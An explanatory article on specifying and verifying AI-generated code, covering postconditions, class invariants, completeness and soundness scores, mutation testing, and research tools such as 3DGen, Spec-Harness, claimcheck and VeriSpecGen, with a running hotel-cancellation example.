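The one-in-eight figure combines the results of every model and prompt. The best single combination caught 47 bugs, or 9%, and only 39% of its postconditions compiled and accepted the corrected code, so users would have had to weed out the rest. Still, Daikon, an older tool, found a valid condition for only one of 101 bugs that other methods had caught. It infers conditions by observing a program as it runs, so it tends to miss bugs or treat them as normal behaviour.

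Some rules apply to stored data rather than to any one function. A *class invariant* is a condition on the data that every operation must preserve. At the hotel, one invariant could be that no room has two bookings for the same night. Making a booking, changing its dates and restoring a cancelled one must all preserve this, as must any operation that agents add later. Lahiri writes that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions, and describes a system, ClassInvGen, that generates invariants for C++ data structures. This invariant isn't a sufficient specification on its own, because a booking system that rejects every guest would also satisfy it.

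### Logical contracts

A logical contract can express conditions that a running program has no practical way to evaluate. For the duplicates example, it could be

`for all x: x is in result ⇔ x occurs exactly once in items`

This condition applies to every integer, whether or not it is in either list, and a verifier can prove that it holds for every possible input. But a formal specification must be precise about everything that matters. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a full formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Verified code must also exchange data with databases and other software that nobody has verified. Lahiri adds that it is not yet clear what a postcondition means for some software, such as a machine learning pipeline.

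Types, which restrict the values a piece of code can handle, provide a few of the same guarantees with less effort. In some languages, a programmer can give matrix multiplication a type that requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows, and code that breaks the rule won't compile.

### Generating the code from the specification

With a domain-specific language, the specification can replace the handwritten program. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) applies this to parsers, the code that checks whether incoming network data has the right format. Mistakes in parsers are a leading source of security holes because attackers can send any data they like. *3DGen* uses 3D, a small language for describing data formats. A tool called EverParse turns a 3D description into C code, with a proof that the code accepts exactly that format and never reads outside the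 data it receives.

One of the paper's examples is an option in TCP, a basic internet protocol. The first byte gives the kind of option, and the option's description in 3D includes the constraint `Kind == 0 || Kind == 1 || Kind == 2`. Nothing follows kinds 0 and 1. Kind 2 is followed by a length byte and a two-byte size. The internet standard sets the length to 4, but the paper's simplified example doesn't include that constraint, so the generated parser would also accept a length of 9. EverParse would still prove that parser correct, because it checks the parser against the 3D description, not the standard.

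3DGen uses AI agents to write the 3D description from the text of a standard. A solver generates data packets that exercise the description's different branches, and the network analyser Wireshark labels each packet as valid or invalid. The agents revise the description until it agrees with the labels.

At first this worked for 9 of 20 network formats. The researchers traced the 11 failures to Wireshark, which often accepts packets that the standards forbid. Two researchers corrected the labels by hand, and 3DGen then had a passing description for all 20 formats. The result is impressive for 2024 models, but it depended on people reading and interpreting the standards.

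For seven of the formats, the researchers could compare 3DGen's descriptions with ones that experts had written. Two pairs were equivalent. In three cases the experts had made a mistake, and in the other two, TCP and IPv4, the AI had left out constraints. EverParse generated 615 lines of C from the AI's 45-line TCP description. A person can read the description much more easily than the C code, but the expert's version had 161 lines, partly because it contained constraints that the AI had left out.

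Somebody has to build the language and the code generator first, which makes sense only for a kind of program that many people need. Users also have to learn the language, although a designer can make that easier. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a specification language for programs that configure servers. The language is close to English, so that users who can't program can confirm what they asked for. On 21 tasks, the paper's verifier proved 83% of the correct programs correct and identified 92% of the incorrect ones.

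### Security, speed and side effects

The owner who asks for online cancellation probably won't mention how fast it should be or who else can see the bookings. An ordinary postcondition can't express speed, because it relates outputs to inputs and leaves out time. A usable speed requirement needs a time limit, a load and a machine. For example, when 200 guests cancel at once, 99% of cancellations must finish within two seconds on the hotel's server. This usually has to be checked with a load test rather than a proof, because the result depends on the hardware and the network.

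Some security requirements are rules about who can do what, such as that only staff and the guest who made a booking can cancel it. These rules are easy to write but also easy to leave incomplete. Kiro's model requirement for logging in is that anyone who enters the right details for an existing account must get a logged-in session. A system that logs everybody in, whatever password they type, meets this requirement. A security specification therefore also has to cover what must never happen.

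Privacy is harder because it involves comparing two runs of the program. To require that guest A learns nothing about other guests, one could write

`for all x₁, x₂: if x₁ and x₂ look the same to A, then C(x₁) and C(x₂) look the same to A`

where C is the program and the inputs include everyone's bookings. Observing a single run can never show that a program breaks this rule. The rule is also too strict for a hotel, since guest A finds out that somebody has booked the last room as soon as the website shows no vacancies. The specification needs an exception for availability, and someone has to decide how much the exception may reveal.

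Specifications also often omit side effects. Councilman and colleagues asked models for code that sets a variable in a server's configuration file. Some of the code searched for lines beginning with the variable's name, so setting "key" could also overwrite "keys". That code would still satisfy a postcondition that "key" has the right value. The specification should also require every other line to stay unchanged.

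Requests rarely mention the rules that apply to a whole project, so a team can write them down once. Spec Kit keeps them in a file called the constitution, and Kiro keeps them in steering files. Where possible, enforcing these rules with tools is safer. The 3D language, for example, enforces memory safety without its users having to remember to request it.

Other qualities are hard to write down. A team can list known attacks and test for each, but a requirement that the software be "secure" also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Ease of use depends on people, so the nearest substitute is a target, such as nine in ten guests cancelling without phoning the front desk. The hotel can measure that only once guests are using the page. Agarwal and colleagues found that some practitioners put "no shortcuts" in their specifications. Most programmers would know what that means, but it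 would be hard to write a test for it.

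## Testing whether a specification is complete

A postcondition is true or false for a given input and output, no matter what produced the output, so anyone can test it before any code exists by making up outputs and checking which ones it accepts. The hotel's refund contract should accept a full refund for a guest who cancels 72 hours before check-in and reject one for a guest who cancels 47 hours before.

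A code contract can be tested by running it on those numbers. A logical contract may contain conditions that no program can run, so in 2024 Lahiri proposed another way to test it. A script replaces the body of the function with one fixed input and one fixed output, and the verifier tries to prove that the postcondition holds for that pair. This is usually much easier than proving something about real code, but it can still be hard. For example, to confirm that 97 is prime, the verifier has to rule out every possible divisor from 2 to 96.

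### Three scores

The tests need examples that someone has labelled right or wrong. Let T⁺ be a set of inputs paired with correct outputs, T⁻ a set of inputs paired with wrong outputs, and D a set of inputs that the program must handle. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, as before.

```
soundness score    = share of pairs (x, y) in T⁺ for which Q(x, y) is true
completeness score = share of pairs (x, y) in T⁻ for which Q(x, y) is false
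input coverage     = share of inputs x in D for which P(x) is true
```

*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines all three under other names. A score below 1 means something is wrong with the specification or the examples. A score of 1 is weaker evidence, because the examples are only a sample.

A postcondition can easily get a perfect score for accepting correct outputs or for rejecting wrong ones if it fails on the other measure. The postcondition "true" accepts every output, including the wrong ones, while "false" rejects them all. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for postconditions, therefore gives credit for completeness only to postconditions that accept the correct output in every test that has one.

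### The elements two lists share

Lahiri's main example is a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it, and expert reviewers gave it their top label, "strong". It has two requirements:

```
for all x: x is in result ⇒ x is in a and x is in b
for all i < j: result[i] ≠ result[j]
```

The first line requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the second bars duplicates. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3]. The "two-way" column below uses ⇔ instead of ⇒, which also requires every element that appears in both lists to be in the result.

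| Output | What is wrong with it | One-way version | Two-way version |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | Nothing | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | Leaves out 2 and 3 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Leaves out 3 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | 4 is in only one list | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Repeats 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 2] | Depends on the user | Accepts | Accepts |

Leaving [3, 2] aside, the one-way version rejects two of the four wrong outputs, which gives a completeness score of 0.5, and the two-way version rejects all four. The repair needs both lines. Lahiri's 2026 article gives only the corrected first line, which would accept [2, 2, 3] on its own.

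Both versions accept [3, 2]. If the user doesn't care about order, [3, 2] is a correct output and belongs in T⁺, so a specification that rejected it would be unsound. If the user wants the order of the first list, [3, 2] belongs in T⁻, and the two-way version's score drops from 1 to 0.8 even though the specification hasn't changed. The request to find the shared elements doesn't mention order, so only the user can settle which score is right.

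The ban on duplicates is a choice too. For the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some users would want [2, 2] and others [2].

Lahiri considered a stricter test, which a postcondition would pass only if it ruled out every output except the one in the example. The two-way version would fail because it accepts both [2, 3] and [3, 2], even if the user was happy with either. The test would also fail a nearly complete specification and an empty one alike.

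In the 2024 paper, Lahiri ran the scoring on 64 specifications that people had already labelled. The scores mostly matched the labels, but at least three specifications with the top label were incomplete, including this one. The tests also exposed mistakes in the examples, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25, so a specification may fail a test because the test is wrong.

### A specification that permits no inputs

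Nair and colleagues show why input coverage needs its own score. Their requirement is to return any integer y greater than a given integer x. The program must handle x = −1, 0 and 1. For each of these, the correct examples are x + 1 and x + 2, and the wrong ones are x and x − 1. They then wrote specifications with known defects:

| Precondition | Input coverage | Postcondition | Soundness score | Completeness score |
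|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | y > x | 1 | 1 |
| true | 1 | y ≥ x | 1 | 1/2 |
| true | 1 | y = x + 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x > 0 | 1/3 | y > x | 1 | 1 |
| false | 0 | y > x | 1 | 1 |

The last specification scores perfectly on outputs, but its precondition permits no inputs, so any code meets it. Testing only the postcondition would not reveal this problem.

The specification in the third row is much less worrying. It is unsound because it rejects x + 2, but it only limits the programmer's choices, since every program that meets it still gives the user an acceptable answer.

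Nair and colleagues built these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how often models write such preconditions. Their runs with GPT-5.6 Sol didn't measure input coverage, and about three-quarters of the failures recorded in the output tests involved errors in the testing software.

### Finding the clause to change

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, apply this kind of testing to Java and use the scores to guide repairs. One of their examples is a function called changeCase, which swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote this specification for it:

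- Precondition: the character is between 'A' and 'z' in the computer's character order.
- Postcondition: if the character is a lowercase letter, the result is an uppercase letter.

A verifier proves that the code meets this specification. But for the input 'b' the postcondition accepts both 'B' and 'C', and for the input 'B' it accepts any output. The precondition also excludes '+', which the function handles correctly. The postcondition must be stronger and the precondition weaker, so a single score for the whole specification wouldn't much help an agent trying to fix it.

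Spec-Harness reports four scores, each of which suggests a different repair:

| Share of | If it is low |
|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | The postcondition is wrong or too strong |
| Wrong outputs rejected | Strengthen the postcondition |
| Valid inputs admitted | Weaken the precondition |
| Invalid inputs excluded | Strengthen the precondition |

An invalid input is one that makes the function fail, such as an empty list when the function needs at least one element. No character makes changeCase fail, so the last score doesn't apply to it.

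Misu and colleagues compare this with an existing method that plants faults in the code and counts how many of the faulty versions fail verification. On changeCase, the model's specification scored 0.36 with that method. Removing the bad precondition, one of the specification's two defects, raised the score only to 0.39, and that gain came from a limitation of the verifier. An exact postcondition scored 0.94 rather than 1 because two of the 33 "faulty" versions behaved just like the original, so an agent aiming for 1 would never know that it had finished.

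Spec-Harness also treats failed proofs more carefully than Lahiri's method. If Lahiri's method can't prove that the specification accepts an output, it takes this as a sign that the specification rejects the output. Spec-Harness uses the verifier to try to prove acceptance and, separately, rejection. If neither proof succeeds, it leaves the example out of the score.

The two 2026 papers calculate completeness differently. Spec-Harness counts a wrong output as rejected only if the precondition admits the input, so the specification with the precondition "false" would score 0 for completeness instead of 1. The difference matters for Houdini, an older tool that builds specifications from templates. Houdini had the highest verification rate in the study, but in 91% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

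Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 specifications that had already passed a verifier, some of which had no postcondition. About 65% accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs, 40% rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones, and 36% did both. Many of the specifications came from older models, so current models may do better.

A more basic limit is that the tools and models wrote these specifications from existing code, and the researchers treated that code's outputs as correct. The scores therefore measure how well a specification describes the program. If the program doesn't do what the user intended, a specification that captures that intent would score badly. When there is no code yet, a person has to supply or approve the correct outputs. The scores are also approximate. Two PhD students rated 100 of the specifications, and the combined output score matched their judgement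 of adequacy on 67.

Still, agents can use the scores to write better specifications. The coding agent Codex wrote an adequate specification for 60% of tasks on one benchmark when it had only the verifier, and for 75% when it could also run Spec-Harness. On a harder benchmark, its share rose from 25% to 41%. The researchers judged adequacy on examples that the agent had not seen. Claude Code and a third agent improved less, and across the three agents and two benchmarks, three of the six gains were statistically significant. Stronger specifications are also harder to prove. On the harder benchmark, the share of Claude Code's specifications that passed the verifier fell from 68% to 45% when it could run Spec-Harness.

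### Where the wrong outputs come from

An easy way to produce wrong outputs is to make small changes to correct ones, which is called *mutation*. Lahiri's script flips true and false, adds or subtracts a random number from 1 to 10, changes or adds a character in a string, and drops or inserts an element in a list. Spec-Harness changes an integer by 1 or 2 in either direction and also tries 0. A mutated output can still be correct, as [3, 2] might be, so someone may have to check the mutated outputs too.

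Rules like these can miss an obvious mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 30 specifications of a function that finds the last position in a list, counting from 0, where a number is smaller than the one before it. The function should return −1 if there is no such position. The most common mistake in the specifications was to accept −1 for every list.

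Suppose a specification makes that mistake and is otherwise exact. For the list [1, 2, 3, 0], the right answer is 3, and Spec-Harness's rule for integers would produce the wrong answers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 0. The specification rejects all five and gets a perfect score, although a program that always returned −1 would satisfy it. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1, and subtracting 2 gives −1, which the specification wrongly accepts. Dai and colleagues give a realistic program that fails on this same list because its search stops one position too early.

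A specification's score depends on the mix of mistakes in the test set as well as their range. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a function that reports whether an item is in a list. The existing specification required that any match the function reports be real, but it did not require the function to find every item that is there. Of the eight wrong outputs in the test set, two were false matches and six were missed items, so the specification scored 2/8. With six false matches and two missed items, it would have scored 6/8.

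Huang and colleagues had a language model choose wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept. When the task was to find the largest number in [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the model chose 3, 100 and 14 (the sum of the list). A specification can get a perfect score because it is good or because the tests are poor, so they then asked a model which mistakes could still get through and added tests for those. They produced about 58,000 wrong outputs for roughly $250, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

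Real mistakes are a better source where they exist. *Verus-SpecGym* has an average of 55 wrong outputs per problem, many of them taken from the programming site Codeforces, where contestants try to break each other's programs. Most new software has no such archive. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) instead asks a model to plant natural-looking mistakes in correct programs, such as updating the wrong variable. It keeps only the faulty programs that pass at least one test and fail at least one, which removes harmless changes and programs too broken to be informative. It is an open question whether these planted mistakes resemble the ones that coding agents make.

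Even with perfectly realistic mistakes, a small set would leave a lot of room for error. Suppose a specification accepts a share q of all the wrong outputs that real programs produce. The chance that it rejects every one of n randomly chosen wrong outputs is

`(1 − q)ⁿ`

Spec-Harness uses at most 25 wrong outputs per task. A specification that accepted 11% of real mistakes would have about a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting all 25. Detecting a specification that accepted only 1% of them, with the same reliability, would take about 300 wrong outputs.

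Once code has a proof, developers can mutate its specification too. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) makes the specification slightly stricter and checks whether the proof still passes. If it does, the code meets a stricter specification than the original, and a developer has to decide whether the difference matters. Together with other checks, this method helped find ten specification bugs across six real verified systems, including an Amazon encryption library.

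### Complete relative to a list of risks

Only the user knows what they would reject, so tests can establish that a specification rejects all of it only if the user can judge every possible pair of input and output. This is feasible for a function with three yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, which has only 16 such pairs. A function that takes a price or a date has too many to judge. Even a user who judges every pair may get some wrong or later change their mind.

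Comparing the specification with an expert's doesn't avoid this problem. Nair and colleagues describe a benchmark whose reference specification for the area of a triangle contains a misplaced condition, so it accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of PBT for Validating Formal Specifications*, a 2026 blog post from Proofs and Intuitions, reports that property-based testing (PBT), which requires few resources, found missing requirements in 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks.

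Sometimes a complete specification isn't desirable. *Specifying Reusable Components* (2010) gives the example of an operation that adds an item to a general-purpose container. A stack and a queue put the new item in different positions, so a specification that covers both has to leave the position unspecified.

Engineers who build safety-critical systems use narrower definitions of completeness that they can check. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (2015) describes an avionics project in which a set of requirements counted as complete if it gave the input conditions for every output. For a temperature check, this meant that every reading had to count as a success, a temporary failure or a permanent failure, and the study shows how to write that as a condition for a verifier. Even so, the original requirement for this function had a subtle flaw, which carried over into the formal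 version.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) starts from harm instead. Engineers work out every way a component could contribute to a hazardous event, then argue that the requirements deal with each one. The same approach works for ordinary software. For each risk on a list, someone writes a condition Bad(x, y) that describes the harmful outcome, and a verifier tries to prove

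`for all x, y: if Bad(x, y), then Q(x, y) is false`

This covers every input, so it doesn't depend on a lucky choice of wrong outputs. The hotel's list might include refunding more than the guest paid, refunding after the deadline and sending the refund to someone else's card. The contract `refund == (price if hours_left >= 48 else 0)` rules out the first two for every booking, as long as `price` is what the guest paid. It doesn't rule out the third, because it doesn't specify which card receives the refund. The owner would have found this gap before anyone wrote the code.

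Completeness in this sense is achievable, but it depends on the quality of the list. Nobody can prove that the list is complete, for the same reason that nobody can prove that the specification is. However, a hotel owner who can't read a postcondition can still read a list of things that must never happen, and probably add to it. Goldweber and colleagues mention a verified smart contract in which the company Notional Finance found a flaw in January 2022 that allowed double spending. Manual inspection had missed the flaw, and the proof had passed because part of the specification had no content. Almost anyone listing the risks of a financial contract would put double spending near the top, and checking the specification against that entry would probably have exposed the gap.

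## Checking a specification against the original request

Labelled outputs and lists of risks have to come from somebody who knows what the software is for. Someone who asks a model for a program may have only the request, and the same model may also write the specification, based on its own interpretation of that request. If the interpretation is wrong, a verifier can correctly prove that the code meets the specification on every input, even though the code doesn't do what the person wanted.

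### Specifications that describe the bug

Wang and colleagues gave three models a request and a C program, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. People had written the 1,403 programs for 500 programming-contest problems, and 903 of the programs gave wrong answers. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then tried to prove that each program met its specification.

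A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification. But a wrong program can also fail because the specification misstates the request, or because the proof is too hard for the verifier. To separate these cases, the researchers turned each specification into runtime checks and ran the wrong program on up to 40 contest tests:

| Label | Verification | What the runtime checks did |
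|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails | Stopped more than 40% of the runs that gave wrong answers |
| Wrong | Fails | Stopped 40% of those runs or fewer |
| Weak | Passes | Stopped at most 40% of those runs, and at most 10% of the runs that gave right answers |
| Misled | Passes | Anything else |
| Other | Either | Too many tests could not run or took too long |

Each model wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs. The last column counts specifications that Frama-C could not read because they contained errors.

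| Model | Correct | Wrong | Misled | Weak | Other | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 103 | 48 | 35 | 82 | 413 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 156 | 27 | 6 | 303 | 176 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 | 109 | 36 | 33 | 116 | 390 |

The worst outcome for a user is a wrong program that passes. This happened 185 times across the three models, 111 times with a misled specification and 74 times with a weak one. It was most common with the simplest code. GPT-5.4-mini wrote specifications that passed for 29 of the 72 wrong programs without branches or loops, but for only 4 of the 307 with nested loops. When it saw the request and the code, none of its specifications for *correct* programs with nested loops passed either, so the lower rate isn't due to better specifications.

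The labels are approximate. The rule for "correct" is lenient because it doesn't check whether the specification also rejects right answers. The rule for "misled" is indirect. Once a verifier has proved that a program meets a postcondition, the program's own runs shouldn't violate it, so if a check stops a run, the cause is probably something else, such as a precondition that excludes the input. A specification that copied the bug exactly could therefore be labelled "weak". Hand labels are better evidence on this point, and in a hand-labelled sample of 150 specifications, misled ones also outnumbered weak ones, 48 to 27.

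GPT-5.5's result is especially uncertain. It often defined its own auxiliary functions and axioms, which the runtime checks couldn't handle, so 303 of its specifications were classed as "other". If all of those were faithful, its share of correct specifications would rise from 26% to 60%. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning to get concise answers, so current models may do much better with it on. On the other hand, contest problems spell out their requirements more fully than most people do when they ask for software.

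### Why the code helps and misleads

A specification writer has a good reason to look at the code. To prove anything about a loop, a verifier usually needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass, such as "the stored number is the largest so far". Writing one requires knowing what the loop does and what its variables are called. On the 500 correct programs, 18% of specifications passed when the models saw the request and the full code, compared with 9% when they saw the request and only the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output).

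With the code alone, 23% passed. Removing the request made the specifications *easier* to prove, and one of the study's examples illustrates why. The request defines a shape that starts as one cell and grows by adding every cell that shares a side with it, and asks how many cells the n-th shape has. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, which is right. Seeing only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When it also saw the request, GPT-5.5 defined the count step by step, as the request does:

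`count(1) = 1, and count(n) = count(n − 1) + 4(n − 1)`

This is closer to what the person asked for, but proving that it matches the formula requires induction, which Frama-C's automatic solvers couldn't manage.

Suppose the program had mistakenly returned 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives 5 cells for the first shape instead of 1. A postcondition copied from the code would contain the same error, so the program would pass just as quickly, but it would fail against the step-by-step version.

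One possible remedy is to derive the precondition and postcondition from the request before bringing in the code. Wang and colleagues tried something like this, and by itself it made almost no difference. They then added up to three rounds of repair, in which a model revised the specification based on the verifier's response, with a second prompt used to decide whether to stop. For correct programs, the share of specifications that passed rose from 18% with a single prompt to 24%. For wrong programs, the share with a correct specification rose from 25% to 29%.

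Most of the second gain came from the two weaker models. GPT-5.5's share of correct specifications peaked after one round of repair and then declined. A failed proof is a good reason to change the specification when the program is right, but it may also mean that the program has a bug that violates the specification. In that case, a model that keeps revising can remove the requirement that exposed the bug.

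The study also compared formal specifications with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons through the code in plain English and decides whether the code meets the request. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 averaged 91% accuracy across correct and incorrect programs, far above the formal method. The comparison is uneven because rejecting an incorrect program counted for the formal method only if its specification was also correct, while HoarePrompt needed only the right verdict. Still, an informal check that is usually right may be more useful than a proof that the code meets the wrong specification.

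### Translating the specification back into English

claimcheck, the tool that Amster and colleagues built, compares the specification with the request directly. It uses two models:

1. The first model receives the specification and any definitions needed to read it, but not the request. It writes out in plain English what the specification guarantees.
2. The second model, the judge, receives the request and this English account, but not the specification. It decides whether the two texts promise the same thing and, if they don't, names the difference.

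One test case is a function that should remove the front element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. Its Dafny postcondition is

`a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

The slice on the left starts at the first element and stops just before the last. For [7, 8, 9], the request requires [8, 9], but this postcondition requires [7, 8]. The first model described the result as "all elements except the last one". The judge compared that description with the request to remove the first element and reported that the function removes an element from the wrong end.

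The first model isn't given the request, because a reader who expects the front element to be removed may read that into the slice. When Amster and colleagues gave it the request, the share of unfaithful specifications that claimcheck caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. Results also got worse when they showed the judge the specification as well as the English account.

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs, each with a request and a formal statement. Researchers usually make unfaithful examples by introducing errors into faithful ones, so a judge could do well by noticing which statements look edited. To prevent this, the researchers included controls, about a third of the pairs, in which they rewrote the statement without changing its meaning, for instance by adding "and true". A judge that treats every odd-looking statement as wrong will misjudge these controls.

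The score averages the percentage of faithful statements accepted and the percentage of unfaithful statements rejected, so accepting everything scores 50. In the middle row, a single model has the same list of harmless rewrites and typical mismatches to guide it as claimcheck's judge.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
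| The same call with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Only the 362 Dafny pairs concern programs. The rest concern competition mathematics problems, stated in the languages of three proof assistants. Most of claimcheck's improvement over the call with hints came from raising fewer false alarms rather than catching more defects. On Lean, claimcheck rejected 88% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 96% for the call with hints. On Dafny, claimcheck raised slightly fewer false alarms and caught slightly more defects.

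If most specifications are faithful, false alarms can outnumber real problems. Suppose 50 specifications in 1,000 are unfaithful. At its detection and false-alarm rates on Dafny, claimcheck would flag 47 of them, along with about 79 of the 950 faithful ones. Someone would have to read about 126 reports to find the 47 real problems, although each report names the supposed difference.

The two-step method also helps strong judges less. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, it gained 19 to 25 points over a single call. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, which already scored 91 to 95 in a single call, it gained only 1 to 4 points. With hints, the single call came within a point of the two-step method on all four languages. These comparisons used the weaker version of claimcheck, in which the judge also sees the specification. The English account is also useful because a hotel owner who can't read Dafny can read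 it and may notice something that both models missed.

### Running the specification

*Verus-SpecGym* checks specifications by running them as code instead of relying on a model's judgment. It has 581 contest problems, and a specification fails if it gives the wrong verdict on even one test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, wrote passing specifications for 78% of the problems, and GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 58%.

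One problem asks for a range of whole numbers to be split into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair share no factor above 1. Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since it accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. The wrong outputs in the test set exposed the mistake.

When asked to judge its own specifications, Codex approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. Among the problems for which Codex had written a wrong specification, the researchers could also test its code on 187. It had solved 153 of those in Python, so a failure to understand the problems doesn't explain most of the bad specifications. Writing a correct program and specifying what makes any program correct seem to be partly separate skills.

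Running the specification against tests gives stronger evidence than a judge does, and a failed test gives a concrete example to show the user. But *Verus-SpecGym* takes its tests from contest archives, and most new software has no such archive. If a model writes the tests instead, they are based on its own interpretation of the request.

### Tracing each requirement

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriSpecGen, which tries to make model-written tests thorough by splitting a request into requirements small enough to test one at a time. A request for the most frequent number in a list becomes three requirements: the list must not be empty, no other number may occur more often than the result, and a rule settles ties. The model writes tests for each requirement, and VeriSpecGen records which requirement each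 test belongs to.

In the list [1, 2], both numbers occur once, and the tie rule excludes 2. If the specification accepts 2, the failed test points to the tie rule, and the model rewrites only that clause. Once every test passes, the model looks for new inputs and outputs that the specification might handle incorrectly.

VeriSpecGen raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 59% to 87% on the *VERINA* tasks, which Ye had also helped to create. VeriSpecGen had no access to the benchmark's own tests, so the gain isn't just a matter of the model passing tests it wrote. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain either, since Opus 4.5 reached only 72% when it revised its specifications using its own judgement, and 74% when it used tests but no separate requirements. With a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, both of these simpler methods did worse than writing the specification once, while the full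 method raised the score from 29% to 50%.

A language model produced the requirements, the tests and the program that supplied the expected outputs. If the model's interpretation of the request omits ties, there will be no requirement about ties, no test for them and nothing to trace. However, splitting the request into three short sentences makes that interpretation visible, so a person can read them and see that a requirement is missing.

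### Comparing code with specification

Another approach is to generate the code and the specification from the same request and see where they conflict. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) presents ProofRover, which does this for Dafny. The tool keeps the parts that agree, changes the parts that conflict, and translates the result into English for the developer to inspect.

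Their example is a function that finds the position of the first odd value in an array. For [2, 2, 4] the generated code returns −1, but the generated specification requires the returned position to always hold an odd number. The verifier reports the conflict, which arises because the request didn't specify what to do when there is no odd value.

ProofRover's first repair changes the specification so that it applies only when the returned position is inside the array. The code and specification now agree, but a function that always returned −1 would also pass. The developer's test rules out such a function by requiring a position inside the array for [2, 3, 4]. When ProofRover also made specifications agree with tests, their average completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.88.

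ProofRover resolved an average of 37% of 60 programs that conflicted with their specifications, compared with 21% for simply asking the model to fix the errors. Those were 2024 models, and current ones would probably resolve far more. But agreement reached through repair is weaker evidence than agreement on the first attempt, because ProofRover can change the code or the specification until they match. In the example, both also came from a single prompt, so neither was an independent reading of the request. Mirchev and colleagues say that agreement adds trust but doesn't give an absolute guarantee.

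### Misreadings that models share

All of these methods gain strength from a second reading that could have come out differently. Suppose two models each misread a request with probability m, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

`P(both misread) = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)`

With m = 0.1 and independent errors, both misread 1% of requests. With ρ = 0.5 the figure is 5.5%, so the second model removes less than half of the errors. With ρ = 1 it removes none. (Two models that misread a request in different ways may still disagree, which would reveal the problem.)

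Results from *Verus-SpecGym* suggest that models' failures on specifications are substantially correlated. The three strongest models tested all failed on the same 95 of the 581 problems, but about 27 would be expected if each model failed independently at its own rate. Three runs of GPT-5.3 Codex all failed on the same 24% of the problems, compared with an expected 8% if the runs failed independently. Part of the excess arises because some problems are harder for every model, but this shared difficulty also makes a second opinion least useful on the problems where users most need one.

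Studies of code can examine the mistakes themselves. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program. This time, five coding-agent systems wrote it in three programming languages. The researchers then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that had passed an initial screen. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

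Many of the faulty versions made the same geometric mistake. The specification required a test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but the agents computed the circle that passes *through* all three. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), that circle has radius 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 is enough to contain them. Another shared fault arose because the specification did not define how to measure an angle. The choice of method mattered only in very close cases, where rounding could change the answer.

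Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems and found that variety among the models matters more than the number of versions. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. Most of the 12 models were small or old, but the advice to use a different model for the check, rather than a different prompt, seems sensible for specifications too.

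Different models can interpret a request in the same way and still differ from the owner. Suppose they all take "48 hours before check-in" to mean 48 hours before 3 p.m., when the hotel starts admitting guests, while the owner counts from the arrival time that each guest gave. claimcheck finds "at least 48 hours before check-in" in both texts and confirms the match. VeriSpecGen tests cancellations 47 and 48 hours before 3 p.m., and the specification passes. The code agrees with the specification even if different models wrote them, and running the specification on outputs that a model labelled reveals no error.

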